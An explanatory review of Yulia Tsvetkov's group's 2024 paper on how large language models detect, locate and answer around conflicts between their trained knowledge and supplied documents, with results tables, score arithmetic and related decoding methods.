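# Yulia Tsvetkov's group on resolving knowledge conflicts in large language models

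## What is a knowledge conflict, and what did the group ask of language models?

A knowledge conflict is a contradiction between what a large language model learned in training and a text it receives with a question. Chatbots and search assistants encounter these conflicts because they often read web pages or other documents before answering. In *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2024) proposed that a model facing such a conflict should notice it, locate it and give the user both answers. They then built a test of whether existing models could do this.

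The paper has seven authors: Yike Wang and Shangbin Feng (who contributed equally), Heng Wang, Weijia Shi, Vidhisha Balachandran, Tianxing He and Yulia Tsvetkov. It came out of TsvetShop, Tsvetkov's University of Washington research group, which also has members at Carnegie Mellon University. Yike Wang was at the University of California, Berkeley, at the time and later joined the group as a doctoral student. The authors posted a first version in October 2023 and published the final one at COLM 2024, a conference on language modeling.

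### Parametric knowledge and context

A large language model learns to predict the next word by training on a very large body of text. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called parameters or weights, and afterwards the model can answer many factual questions without consulting any text. Its parametric knowledge is whatever it can state from the weights alone, whether true or false. The context is the text the model receives in its prompt, such as a document found by a search engine.

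Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, give an everyday example. Argentina won the men's football World Cup in 2022, so a model that finished training before the summer of 2026 will name Argentina as world champions. Spain beat Argentina in the 2026 final. If a user pastes a report of that match above the question "Who are the world champions?", the model has two answers, Argentina from its weights and Spain from the context.

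Developers put documents into prompts largely because of cases like this one. The weights stay fixed after training while the world changes. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), describes three ways to keep a model current. Developers can edit particular facts in the weights, but this may leave the model inconsistent. They can continue training on newer text, but this takes a lot of computing and can erase older knowledge. Or they can leave the weights alone and fetch relevant documents when a question arrives, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Retrieval avoids these problems, but the old fact remains in the weights, so Xu and colleagues consider conflicts inevitable with this method.

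Outdated training data is a common cause of conflict, as *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) also notes, and in such cases the document is usually right. The document can also be wrong, either because its author made a mistake or because someone planted a falsehood on a web page in the hope that a model would repeat it. Other conflicts concern matters of opinion, where neither answer is the correct one. A model that always trusted the document would answer the World Cup question correctly but would also repeat the planted falsehood.

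It is less clear how often conflicts occur in practice. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that conflicts were rare in a dataset of claims paired with evidence from real sources, and that artificial datasets exaggerated the influence of conflicts on models. Most of the experiments below use artificial conflicts, so they show what a model does when a conflict arises but not how often that happens.

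### Other contradictions, and a confusing name

Xu and colleagues distinguish the conflict between context and parametric knowledge from two other kinds of contradiction. One is a conflict between sources, in which texts in the same prompt contradict each other, such as two match reports that name different winners. The other is inconsistency within the model's parametric knowledge. A model may answer "Argentina" to one phrasing of a question and "France" to another, often because its training data contained both claims. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) points out that researchers have studied this internal inconsistency much less. One difference is that experimenters have some control over a conflict with the context, because they can supply the text.

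The literature uses the term "contextual knowledge conflict" in different ways. Wang and colleagues use it for a contradiction between the context and parametric knowledge. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, use it for conflicts between sources, which they explicitly distinguish from conflicts with parametric knowledge. The two papers have almost the same title but measure different things. In the 2026 paper, OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 61.5% accuracy on questions where some of the supplied evidence was misinformation. That figure measures how well the model weighs one text against another, so it does not update the 2023 results.

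### Earlier work: which source does a model follow?

Before 2023, researchers mostly wanted to know whether a model would answer from its training or from a supplied passage when the two disagreed. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created such conflicts by swapping names in passages. In a passage stating that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917, they replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan". When they asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

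To measure this tendency they kept only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and computed a memorization ratio:

*M* = *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of questions on which the model gives the original answer after the swap, and *p*ₛ the share on which it gives the substitute. In one of Longpre and colleagues' experiments these shares were 17% and 47%, so the ratio was 17/64, or about 27%. The other 36% of answers matched neither, which suggests that the swap often changed the model's answer without making it give the substitute. The ratio rose with model size across models of 60 million to 11 billion parameters. They regarded reliance on parametric knowledge as a fault, and reduced it by training models on passages with swapped names.

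Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, suspected that using a single passage had shaped this result. Practical systems at the time retrieved many passages. The memorization ratio fell from 14.1% when they trained and tested a model with one passage per question to 3.6% with a hundred. Their explanation is that a hundred passages contain the correct answer nearly nine times in ten, so a model trained on them learns to copy from the text. But when they altered only some of the passages, so that the sources also contradicted each other, the model favored the answer that matched its parametric knowledge, and its confidence hardly dropped.

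Swapping names can also make a passage incoherent, as when London is the capital of the United States and contains the Washington Monument, and a model may disregard the passage for that reason. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, therefore had ChatGPT write whole passages supporting a contrary answer. They first asked each model the question without any text and recorded its answer and supporting explanation. They dropped questions on which a model changed its answer after reading its own explanation, because the model had no firm parametric answer to contradict.

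The models usually abandoned their own answers when shown coherent passages that contradicted them. On questions about well-known and less-known entities, with two opposing passages and no supporting one, the memorization ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4. With one passage on each side, it rose to 43% for ChatGPT and about 65% for GPT-4. Xie and colleagues describe this as a strong confirmation bias. The description suits GPT-4 better than ChatGPT, which still chose the opposing answer slightly more often than its own. The order of the passages also affected the ratio, which for the small model Llama2-7B was 33% when the supporting passage came first and 83% when it came last.

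Which source a model followed therefore depended on the number of passages, their coherence and their order. Fouilhé and colleagues later tested 31 openly available models and found that rephrasing the question could also shift reliance on parametric knowledge by 80 percentage points or more. If models behave this way, a user who receives a single answer has little chance of guessing where it came from.

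### A precursor: two answers from one model

One response to this problem is to have the model give both answers and label them. *DisentQA* (Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) had already trained models to do this. Its training data paired each question with two target answers, one contextual and one parametric, and varied the passage. For the question of which country borders both Belarus and Romania, both target answers were "Ukraine" when the passage was unaltered. When "Brazil" replaced "Ukraine" in the passage, the contextual answer became "Brazil" and the parametric answer stayed "Ukraine". When the passage was empty or irrelevant, the contextual answer was "unanswerable".

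The model needed training on all of these types of passages to separate its two answers. On altered test passages, where the two answers should differ, they matched only 18% of the time after the full training. They matched 92% of the time when the training left out irrelevant and empty passages, and nearly 100% of the time when it left out altered passages. The full training also made the contextual answer more accurate on altered passages, at about 85% compared with 67% for a model trained only on ordinary passages.

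Neeman and colleagues suggested that a system could use the two answers to tell its user whether they agree or conflict, beginning with words such as "According to this external source, the answer is A". This is very close to what Wang and colleagues later asked for, and the survey by Xu and colleagues lists both papers under the heading "Disentangling Sources". The main difference is that *DisentQA* depends on special training, while Wang and colleagues mostly tested what a general-purpose chatbot could do with suitable instructions.

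### The three goals

Wang and colleagues hold that a model facing a knowledge conflict should do the following:

1. **Identify that a conflict exists.** With the match report in its prompt, the model should recognize that the report contradicts its parametric knowledge.
2. **Pinpoint where the conflict lies.** Most of the report may agree with what the model can state by itself, or concern things on which it has no information. The model should recognize that the conflict affects a question about the current champions and does not affect a question about the number of players in a team.
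3. **Give a distinct answer from each source.** The model should offer Argentina as the answer from its training and Spain as the answer from the report, and leave the choice to the user.

None of the goals requires the model to decide which answer is true. A model with false parametric knowledge can meet all three if it reports this knowledge accurately and keeps it separate from the text. A model can also meet one goal without meeting another. A *DisentQA* model gives two answers to every question, whether or not they differ, so it can meet the third goal without reporting a conflict. Another model might correctly report that something in a long document contradicts its parametric knowledge but fail to find the contradicting sentence.

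A year before Wang and colleagues, Chen and colleagues asked what a model should do when its sources conflict, and answered that it should decline to give any single answer. They trained a separate program to decide when to decline, with moderate success. But a model that abstains withholds information that the user might have been able to judge. Wang and colleagues gave a fuller account of good behavior, in which the model reports the conflict, and they measured each part of that behavior separately, whereas earlier experiments had counted how often a model followed each source. Under their three goals, a model that silently picks one source has failed, even if it picks the right one.

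### How to read the scores

The tests of the three goals are called Task 1, Task 2 and Task 3. The first two consist of yes-or-no questions about whether there is a conflict, and three measures summarize the answers. Precision is the share of reported conflicts that are real. Recall is the share of real conflicts that the model reports. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

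Suppose a test contains 100 real conflicts and a model reports 50, of which 45 are real. Its precision is 45/50 = 0.90, its recall is 45/100 = 0.45, and its F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.60. The ordinary average would be 0.675. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower figure, so a model cannot get a high F1 by reporting only the most obvious conflicts. F1 penalizes reporting too many conflicts less heavily. If half of the cases in a test are real conflicts, a model that always answers "conflict" has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67.

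Wang and colleagues score Task 3 by accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. They report it for answers based on parametric knowledge, for answers based on the context, and for both at once.

Scores also depend on how the experimenter words the request. Zero-shot prompting gives the model an instruction without solved examples, while few-shot prompting puts a handful of solved examples before the question. Chain-of-thought prompting uses solved examples that reason step by step to an answer, which leads the model to write out its own reasoning the same way.

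## How did the group test models, and what did it find?

To test the three goals, the group needed passages that contradicted a model's parametric knowledge at a known point. Wang and colleagues had the model state what it could about a subject, then edited the text to make it false. They ran most of their experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, so the scores below are for models from 2023.

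### Building the conflicts

The group first asked the model for 20 domains of knowledge, such as computer science, then for 10 fields within each domain and 50 entities within each field. An entity could be a concept, a person or an object, such as "neural networks" in the field of artificial intelligence. This produced 10,000 entities, or 9,083 after the group removed duplicates. They preferred this list to a public one because a model probably has some information about things it can name.

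For each entity they then sent the prompt "Give me some context about {entity} in 50 words". The model had no other text to draw on, so the group took its response as its parametric knowledge of the entity. They made a false version of each passage in one of two ways:

- **Substitution (3,080 entities).** A program searched the passage for people, organizations, places, dates and numbers. The group picked one of these at random and replaced it, wherever it occurred, with another of the same type from the same domain. A passage about a treaty might end up with the wrong year.
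- **Shuffling (6,003 entities).** If the program found nothing to replace, the group replaced the subject of the passage with another entity from the same domain and left the rest as it was.

### The three tasks

In Task 1 the model receives one passage, either the original or the false version, and the question "Does the given context conflict with what you know?" The correct answer is "yes" for the false version and "no" for the original.

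Task 2 adds a question about the passage and asks whether there is a conflict over the answer to that question. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, wrote two questions for each pair of passages, one whose answer is the altered term and one about something else in the passage. Of the four possible pairings of passage and question, "yes" is correct only for the false passage with the question about the altered term.

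In Task 3 the model always received the false passage, the question about the altered term, and the instruction "Answer the question based on the given context and your own knowledge respectively." The correct context answer was the altered term, and the correct parametric answer was whatever the model replied when given the question alone. The group dropped questions for which these two answers were the same. In all three tasks a response also had to follow the requested format to count as correct.

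In each task, the group told the model either to look for a conflict or to give two answers. None of the tasks measures unprompted disclosure, which means telling the user about a conflict without being asked about one.

The editing sometimes failed to create a real contradiction. If a company has had several chief scientists, replacing one name with another may leave the sentence true. Five annotators therefore checked a sample and found a perfectly clear conflict in 96% of Task 1 problems and 83.5% of Task 2 problems. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.51, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, so they often disagreed about what was clear. Because about one in six Task 2 problems was unclear, even a very good model would probably not get a perfect score.

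### One conflict, several ways of asking

Besides zero-shot, few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting, the group tried four other methods. In self-ask prompting, the model generates and answers follow-up questions before giving its final answer. In generated knowledge prompting, it generates statements about the subject, then receives them as extra input. In break-down prompting, it evaluates the passage one sentence at a time. Self-consistency takes the most common answer from five sampled responses, and the group combined it with chain-of-thought and generated knowledge prompting.

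An example in the paper's appendix shows how these methods can fail. The original passage defines Pareto optimality, a state in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. The group made the false version by replacing "Pareto optimality" with "trade balance", which actually means the difference between a country's exports and imports.

On Task 1 the model answered "no" under both zero-shot and few-shot prompting. With chain-of-thought prompting it had to list what it could state about trade balance and count the inconsistencies, but it repeated the false definition as its own knowledge and counted zero. When the group sampled five such responses, one gave the correct definition, counted two inconsistencies and answered "yes", but the other four made "no" the majority answer. Self-ask prompting also produced the correct definition, but the model then concluded that there was no contradiction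 because the two definitions "refer to different concepts".

The model made a similar error on Task 2, where the question asked for the name of the economic state. Under self-ask prompting, it gave "trade balance" as the passage's answer and "Pareto efficiency" as its own, but still answered that the two did not contradict each other. So the model can retrieve both answers and fail only at comparing them. Under chain-of-thought prompting, it failed earlier, because it also gave "trade balance" as its own answer.

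Yet on Task 3, with the same passage and question, chain-of-thought prompting produced the two answers the group wanted, "trade balance" from the passage and "Pareto efficiency" from the model's own knowledge. What a model reports as its own knowledge can therefore change with the request. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) similarly notes of its own procedure that an answer a model gives from its own knowledge with the context in view is not a context-free answer. Wang and colleagues obtained the reference answers for Task 3 without the passage, but in all three tasks the model had to recall its knowledge while reading a text that contradicted it.

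### Does the model identify conflicts well?

The table gives the scores for Tasks 1 and 2. The last row, which is not from the paper, shows what a model would score by answering "yes" every time.

| Method | Task 1 precision | Task 1 recall | Task 1 F1 | Task 2 precision | Task 2 recall | Task 2 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.999 | 0.144 | 0.251 | 0.615 | 0.151 | 0.242 |
| Few-shot | 0.999 | 0.351 | 0.520 | 0.395 | 0.860 | 0.541 |
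| Chain-of-thought | 0.998 | 0.639 | 0.779 | 0.843 | 0.375 | 0.519 |
| Chain-of-thought with self-consistency | 0.998 | 0.644 | 0.783 | 0.875 | 0.367 | 0.517 |
| Generated knowledge with self-consistency | 0.999 | 0.475 | 0.644 | 0.508 | 0.499 | 0.504 |
| Self-ask | 0.995 | 0.486 | 0.653 | 0.898 | 0.474 | 0.621 |
| Break-down | 0.863 | 0.693 | 0.768 | 0.614 | 0.413 | 0.494 |
| Always "yes" | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.250 | 1.000 | 0.400 |

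Performance on Task 1 depended heavily on the prompt, although the paper's abstract states that language models "perform well in identifying the existence of knowledge conflicts". The model missed 86% of the conflicts with a plain question and still missed 36% with the best of these methods by F1. The group's own prompt, covered in the next section, reached a slightly higher F1 of 0.802.

Four of the seven methods also score below the "always yes" row on Task 1. The dataset that Wang and colleagues released has one original and one false passage for each entity, so half of the Task 1 cases are conflicts and always answering "yes" gives the F1 of 0.67 mentioned earlier. On Task 2 only one pairing in four is a conflict, so the precision of this strategy falls from 0.5 to 0.25:

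F1 = 2 × 0.25 × 1 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.40

This is a fair comparison for a model that cannot tell the cases apart. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that a classifier with no information about individual cases gets its highest expected F1 by calling them all positive.

It does not follow that zero-shot prompting is worse than guessing. As Lipton and colleagues point out, F1 can also be written in terms of hits, false alarms and misses:

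F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

F1 does not count cases where the model correctly answers "no". On 1,000 false passages and 1,000 originals, a model with zero-shot prompting would catch 144 conflicts, miss 856 and raise almost no false alarms, so its F1 would be 288/1,144, or about 0.25. But it would also answer correctly on nearly all the originals, so its accuracy would be about 1,144/2,000, or 57%. Always answering "yes" would give an accuracy of 50%, and chain-of-thought prompting with self-consistency would give about 82%.

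The paper's results section describes the model's ability on Task 1 as "above-random", which the accuracies support. The abstract's stronger wording fits only some of the prompting methods. A user who relied on a model with a recall of 0.64 for warnings would miss about one conflict in three, and whether that is acceptable depends on the use.

Wang and colleagues noticed that the model tended to answer "no conflict" and worried that its negative answers might not reflect a real assessment. They found the chain-of-thought results reassuring because that method requires the model to give reasons. The trade-balance example weakens this argument, since the model's stated reason was copied from the false passage. The yes-or-no form of the question may also contribute to the tendency to answer "no conflict". *Task Matters* (2025) notes that such questions about a model's knowledge tend to elicit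 agreement with whatever the user asserts. If the model treats the supplied passage as the user's assertion, agreeing with it means answering "no conflict", which would produce high precision and low recall.

### Locating the conflict

Self-ask prompting had the best F1 on Task 2, at 0.621. The group reports a considerable decline from Task 1, which is clearest in the recall of chain-of-thought prompting, which fell from 0.639 to 0.375, and break-down prompting, which fell from 0.693 to 0.413. Zero-shot prompting did about equally badly on both tasks. The F1 of few-shot prompting rose slightly, from 0.520 to 0.541, although conflicts are rarer in Task 2.

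Few-shot prompting is also an exception to the group's claim that precision consistently exceeds recall. Its precision was 0.395 and its recall 0.860. With 1,000 conflicts and 3,000 other pairings, this means the model detected 860 conflicts but also reported about 1,320 that didn't exist. Its accuracy was therefore 64%, well below the 75% that a model would get by always answering "no". Zero-shot prompting had less than half the F1 of few-shot prompting but a higher accuracy, at 76%.

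One possible reason for the false alarms is that the group split the four solved examples in the prompt evenly between "yes" and "no", while only a quarter of the test cases called for "yes". Whatever the reason, changing the prompt could reverse the model's tendency to under-report conflicts.

### Giving both answers

The next table shows the share of questions answered correctly in Task 3. The group left out break-down prompting, which does not suit the task, and self-consistency, which had improved results on Tasks 1 and 2 too little to justify its cost. Because of budget limits, the group tested GPT-4 only on Task 3.

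| Method | GPT-3.5-turbo: parametric answer | GPT-3.5-turbo: context answer | GPT-3.5-turbo: both | GPT-4: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.400 | 0.350 | 0.031 | 0.057 |
| Few-shot | 0.372 | 0.765 | 0.285 | 0.604 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.575 | 0.782 | 0.473 | 0.625 |
| Generated knowledge | 0.643 | 0.814 | 0.551 | 0.656 |
| Self-ask | 0.611 | 0.735 | 0.464 | 0.619 |

With zero-shot prompting, the model almost never gave both answers, even though the instruction asked for them. It usually gave only one. The three figures imply that at least one of the two correct answers appeared in about 72% of responses (0.400 + 0.350 − 0.031), so the low score for "both" is weak evidence of whether the model had the information. Adding two solved examples, which also show the expected format, raised that score from 3% to 29%, and GPT-4's from 6% to 60%.

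With the remaining methods, the parametric answer was harder to get right. GPT-3.5-turbo with generated knowledge prompting gave the correct parametric answer to 64% of questions and both correct answers to 55%, so when it got the parametric answer right, it usually got the context answer right too. This method may have helped because the model wrote down its own knowledge in a separate step.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5-turbo with every method, but even at its best it failed to give both correct answers to about a third of the questions. Wang and colleagues conclude that "mere scaling does not solve the challenge". Results from two models are weak evidence for a claim about scale, and the gap between them narrowed from 32 percentage points with few-shot prompting to 11 with generated knowledge prompting, where the model and the prompt mattered about equally.

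### Subjects, types of conflict and harder material

Scores varied between domains. On Tasks 1 and 2 the model did better in history and health sciences, and on Task 3 it did best in biology. Art history and anthropology were harder. The group suggests that a model does better in domains where its training data contained a lot of conflicting information, but did not test this.

The model also did better on shuffled passages than on substitutions in all three tasks. This is plausible, because changing the subject of a passage can make every sentence false, while changing a date may affect only one. But the two types of conflict are unevenly spread across the domains. In art history, 426 of 485 conflicts are substitutions, so part of the difficulty there may come from the editing method rather than the subject. Yet the model did well on history, even though all but two of its 451 conflicts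 are substitutions, and anthropology was hard even though it consists mostly of shuffled passages. Separating the effects of domain and conflict type would require comparing domains within each type.

The group ran two smaller versions of Task 1 on other material. One used questions that require two facts, such as the capital of the country where an actor was born. The researchers falsified one of the two intermediate answers in 400 cases and left 400 others intact. Chain-of-thought prompting reached an F1 of 0.884, with a recall of 0.995 and a precision of 0.795. The model missed only 2 conflicts and raised 96 false alarms, the opposite of its tendency in the main test. Without step-by-step reasoning, F1 was only 0.497 with zero-shot prompting and 0.446 with few-shot prompting, whose accuracy of 49% was no better than chance. The group cites this test as evidence that models detect conflicts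 well above chance even in two-step questions, but that holds only for chain-of-thought prompting.

The other version was about opinions. The group collected GPT-4-turbo's views on 350 controversial situations, such as protesting for Black Lives Matter, and had GPT-3.5-turbo write an opposing view for each. Chain-of-thought prompting reached an F1 of 0.87, few-shot prompting 0.66, and zero-shot prompting 0.30. The group acknowledges that the test assumes the model has one firm view of each situation.

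### Limits of the test

Every conflict in the main dataset comes from changing a single term, and the replacement is often implausible. In earlier experiments, the models tested by Longpre and colleagues often kept their own answers, while those tested by Xie and colleagues usually gave them up. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes this difference to the quality of the false text. A crude edit might make a conflict easier to notice than a well-written falsehood would.

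The original passages are unusual too, because the model wrote them itself. Nearly perfect precision on Task 1 means that the model rarely reported a conflict when given its own text. A true document by someone else will contain unfamiliar details and phrasing, which might cause more false positives.

*Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) reversed the usual arrangement by selecting questions that models answered wrongly and supplying real documents containing the correct answer. Across six datasets, the three models in the main experiments kept the wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. They were more likely to keep it if it also appeared somewhere in the document. For example, a report of the 2026 World Cup final names both Spain and Argentina. Wang and colleagues replaced every occurrence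 of the original term, so their test largely avoids this source of confusion. Kortukov and colleagues measured which answer a model gave, not whether it noticed the conflict, so their low figures do not show that models would do well on Task 1.

Real documents can also be much less clear-cut. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, searched the web for evidence on claims that fact-checkers had examined. Half of the retrieved passages took no clear stance or had too little information to settle the claim. Among passages that supported a claim, 58% contradicted the verdict that the model Llama 3.1 8B gave without evidence, compared with 97% in one artificial dataset. Wang and colleagues' test doesn't include such unclear passages, so a model could do well on it without being able to tell a contradiction from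 a vague or partly relevant text.

Wang and colleagues also assume that a model has one parametric answer to each question, the first one it gives. They checked this on 600 questions by sampling more answers at a setting that makes responses more varied. About 25% matched the first answer exactly, 65% were synonyms and 10% were mostly invalid or incorrect. The group concludes that most questions have only one parametric answer, which seems reasonable. Still, some errors on Task 3 may come from unstable answers rather than the passage.

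Finally, a parametric answer on Task 3 is scored as correct if it matches the answer the model gives without the passage, whether or not that answer is true. If a model consistently names the wrong inventor of a device, repeating that name counts as correct. This fits the third goal, but the context answer comes from a deliberately falsified passage, so a model could get full marks on a question by giving the user two false answers.

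## Which remedies did the group propose, and how much did they help?

Wang and colleagues wrote a new prompt for each of the three tasks. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, training it further on examples of a task. The prompts raised scores slightly on Tasks 1 and 3 but not on Task 2, while fine-tuning helped considerably on the two tasks where they tried it. Some of the same researchers also worked on making a model follow the supplied text more closely, or decline to answer, when knowledge conflicts.

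### The three prompts

All three prompts include the same solved example, a passage about acetone (the solvent in nail polish remover) whose description fits another chemical, acetamide. The first sentence calls acetone the simplest amide (a type of nitrogen compound) derived from acetic acid. The second calls it a white crystalline solid, and the third mentions its use in making pharmaceuticals, dyes and plastics. Acetone is a colorless liquid and not an amide.

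For Task 1, the example has four steps:

1. The model writes down what it can state about acetone, including that it is a colorless, flammable liquid used in making plastics, fibers and pharmaceuticals.
2. It picks out the sentences that this statement can check, which are the second and third.
3. It judges each of them. The second conflicts with the statement, because a white solid is not a colorless liquid. The third does not.
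4. It judges the remaining sentence against anything else it can recall, and finds a conflict because acetone is not an amide.

This order helped with the trade-balance passage, where the model had copied a false definition under chain-of-thought prompting. With the new prompt, it first wrote the correct definition, then reported a conflict in both sentences. The passage is still in the model's context during the first step, though, so the model could copy from it there too.

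The Task 2 example adds a question about the name of the simplest amide derived from acetic acid. The model first ignores the passage and answers "acetamide". It then looks for sentences in the passage that answer the question, extracts "acetone", compares the two answers and reports a conflict. If no sentence answers the question, it reports no conflict.

For Task 3, the model first answers using only the passage. It then repeats the question, with a reminder to disregard the passage, and answers using only its own knowledge. The group added the repetition because models had trouble retaining information over long stretches of text.

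### Small gains, and a trade-off

The table compares these prompts with the best of the general-purpose methods on each task.

| Task | Measure | Group's prompt | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | F1 | 0.802 | 0.783 (chain-of-thought with self-consistency) |
| Task 2 | F1 | 0.535 | 0.621 (self-ask) |
| Task 3 | Both answers correct | 0.569 | 0.551 (generated knowledge) |

On Task 1, the new prompt raised recall from 0.644 to 0.728 but lowered precision from 0.998 to 0.893, which the group calls a "slight reduction". Suppose again that there are 1,000 false passages and 1,000 originals. Chain-of-thought prompting with self-consistency catches 644 conflicts and raises about one false alarm. The group's prompt catches 728 conflicts but raises about 87 false alarms, since only 89.3% of its roughly 815 reports are correct. The false-alarm rate rises from about 0.1% to 8.7%, and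 accuracy stays at 82%. F1 rises because the prompt catches 84 more conflicts, even though it also raises about 86 more false alarms.

That trade-off could be worthwhile where missing a conflict would do serious harm. It looks worse if conflicts are rare, as Augenstein found they were among claims paired with real evidence. If only 50 of 1,000 passages contained a conflict and the error rates stayed the same, the group's prompt would detect about 36 of them and raise 83 false alarms, so fewer than a third of its warnings would be correct. The older method would detect 32 and raise about one false alarm.

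On Task 2, the group's prompt had lower precision (0.718 compared with 0.898) and lower recall (0.426 compared with 0.474) than self-ask prompting. The group reports that this was its result "after great exploration" and suggests that instructions may be of limited use here. But the self-ask prompt is also a set of instructions, and it is very similar, since it too has the model answer from each source and then compare the answers. The gap between the two prompts suggests that details of wording and order matter a lot.

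The group's test of question wording supports this. They worded the question in Tasks 1 and 2 four ways, apparently on a subset of the data, since the original wording scored somewhat differently than in the main test. With chain-of-thought prompting, F1 on Task 2 was 0.546 when they asked whether the context conflicts with the model's knowledge, and 0.671 when they asked whether the information is consistent with that knowledge. Rewording the question clearly made a large difference, though the 0.671 is not directly comparable with the 0.621 for self-ask prompting. On Task 1, F1 ranged from 0.784 to 0.810 across the four wordings, a larger difference than the 0.019 gained by the group's prompt.

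Few-shot prompting was even more sensitive. Asking about consistency raised its F1 on Task 1 from 0.529 to 0.734 and lowered it on Task 2 from 0.541 to 0.143. These results don't fit Wang and colleagues' conclusion that performance is stable on the whole, though chain-of-thought prompting on Task 1 does. F1 generally leveled off after two solved examples.

The gain on Task 3 was also small, at 1.8 percentage points, and much of it may come from the word "solely". In another wording test, the group asked for two responses, each based "solely" on one source, and left the rest of the method unchanged. The share of questions with both answers correct rose from 49.5% to 54.0% with chain-of-thought prompting and from 27.8% to 45.5% with few-shot prompting. Asking for "two responses" without "solely" raised the few-shot share to 42.0%, which was most of the gain.

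GPT-4 with generated knowledge prompting gave both correct answers to 65.6% of questions, so changing the model helped more than changing the prompt. The paper has no GPT-4 results for the group's own prompts, so it is unknown whether they would have helped GPT-4 too.

### Fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo on conflicts from political science and tested it on geology, so that it could not succeed by memorizing the facts in its training examples. On Task 1, its precision was 0.977, its recall 0.930 and its F1 0.953. With equal numbers of false and original passages, these scores correspond to an accuracy of about 95% and a false-alarm rate of about 2%. The fine-tuned model missed fewer conflicts and raised fewer false alarms than the group's prompt did.

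Fine-tuning raised F1 on Task 2 to 0.745, compared with 0.621 for the best prompt. Recall exceeded precision, so the model no longer tended to answer "no conflict". The group did not fine-tune a model for Task 3, although *DisentQA* had already shown that training can teach a model to give two separate answers.

These are the best results in the paper, but they may not carry over to ordinary documents. The geology and political science passages came from the same editing procedure, and the fine-tuned model may have learned to recognize signs of that editing, such as a name that doesn't fit its sentence. Testing on human-written documents would help settle this.

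### Making the model follow the text

Weijia Shi and Yulia Tsvetkov, who co-wrote the paper, had taken a different approach to conflicts earlier in 2023. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) wanted models to rely more on the context. In their example, LLaMA is given a text saying that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but still answers "Two" when asked how many times Argentina has won.

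Their method, context-aware decoding, changes how a model picks its words. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Context-aware decoding computes these probabilities twice, once with the context (*p*₁) and once without it (*p*₀), and gives each token *y* a new weight:

weight(*y*) = *p*₁(*y*) × (*p*₁(*y*) / *p*₀(*y*))^α

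The method then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The fraction is greater than 1 for tokens that the context makes more likely, and α sets how strongly the fraction affects the weights. With α = 0, the method is ordinary decoding. Shi and colleagues used α = 1 for knowledge conflicts.

For simplicity, the question about the current world champions has only two possible answers in this example. The probabilities in the first two columns are invented.

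| Answer | Without the match report | With the match report | Weight (α = 1) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.6/0.8 = 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Spain | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 × 0.4/0.2 = 0.80 | 0.64 |

The report doubled the probability of "Spain", but not by enough to change the answer under ordinary decoding. Context-aware decoding changes it.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on Longpre and colleagues' passages, in which names had been swapped. The share of answers that exactly matched the substitute rose from 9.6% to 37.7% for LLaMA-30B. It rose only from 73.0% to 77.1% for the largest FLAN-T5 model, which already followed the text most of the time. In another test, models had to end a proverb with an unusual word, as in "Better late than early", and LLaMA-30B's score rose from 25.8% to 50.6%. On both tests, larger models gained more. On unaltered passages,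 LLaMA-30B improved from 23.8% to 34.0%, but the largest FLAN-T5 model fell from 85.5% to 82.5%.

The method does not meet the group's three goals, because the user gets a single answer and is not told about a conflict. It also favors the context whether or not the context is true, so the calculation in the table would be the same if the match report were forged.

### Correcting for unreliable text

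Later work has tried to limit this bias. *CoCoA* (2025) uses an adaptive weight, on the grounds that a fixed α corrects too much when the context and the model agree, and too little when a conflict is subtle. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) first predicts whether there is a conflict, and uses ordinary decoding if there isn't. This prediction resembles the first of the three goals, but the system uses it only to choose a decoding method, and still strengthens the context's influence when it predicts a conflict.

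A passage can also reduce accuracy without clearly contradicting the model. Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, paired questions with passages containing a plausible but wrong detail of the right type, such as a nearby year. Llama-3.1-8B answered 60.4% of these questions correctly without a passage, 36.2% with one, and 11.4% with a passage and context-aware decoding. Their remedy raised accuracy to 66.0% by ignoring the passage at any token where it barely changes the probabilities and the model is already confident without it.

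Tao and Agrawal chose their settings on the same model and test data, which may make that figure optimistic. With the same settings, the larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 46.0%, compared with 44.0% without a passage and 26.6% with context-aware decoding. Their method is also not designed to resist a persuasive falsehood. It follows a passage that changes the probabilities a lot and makes the model confident.

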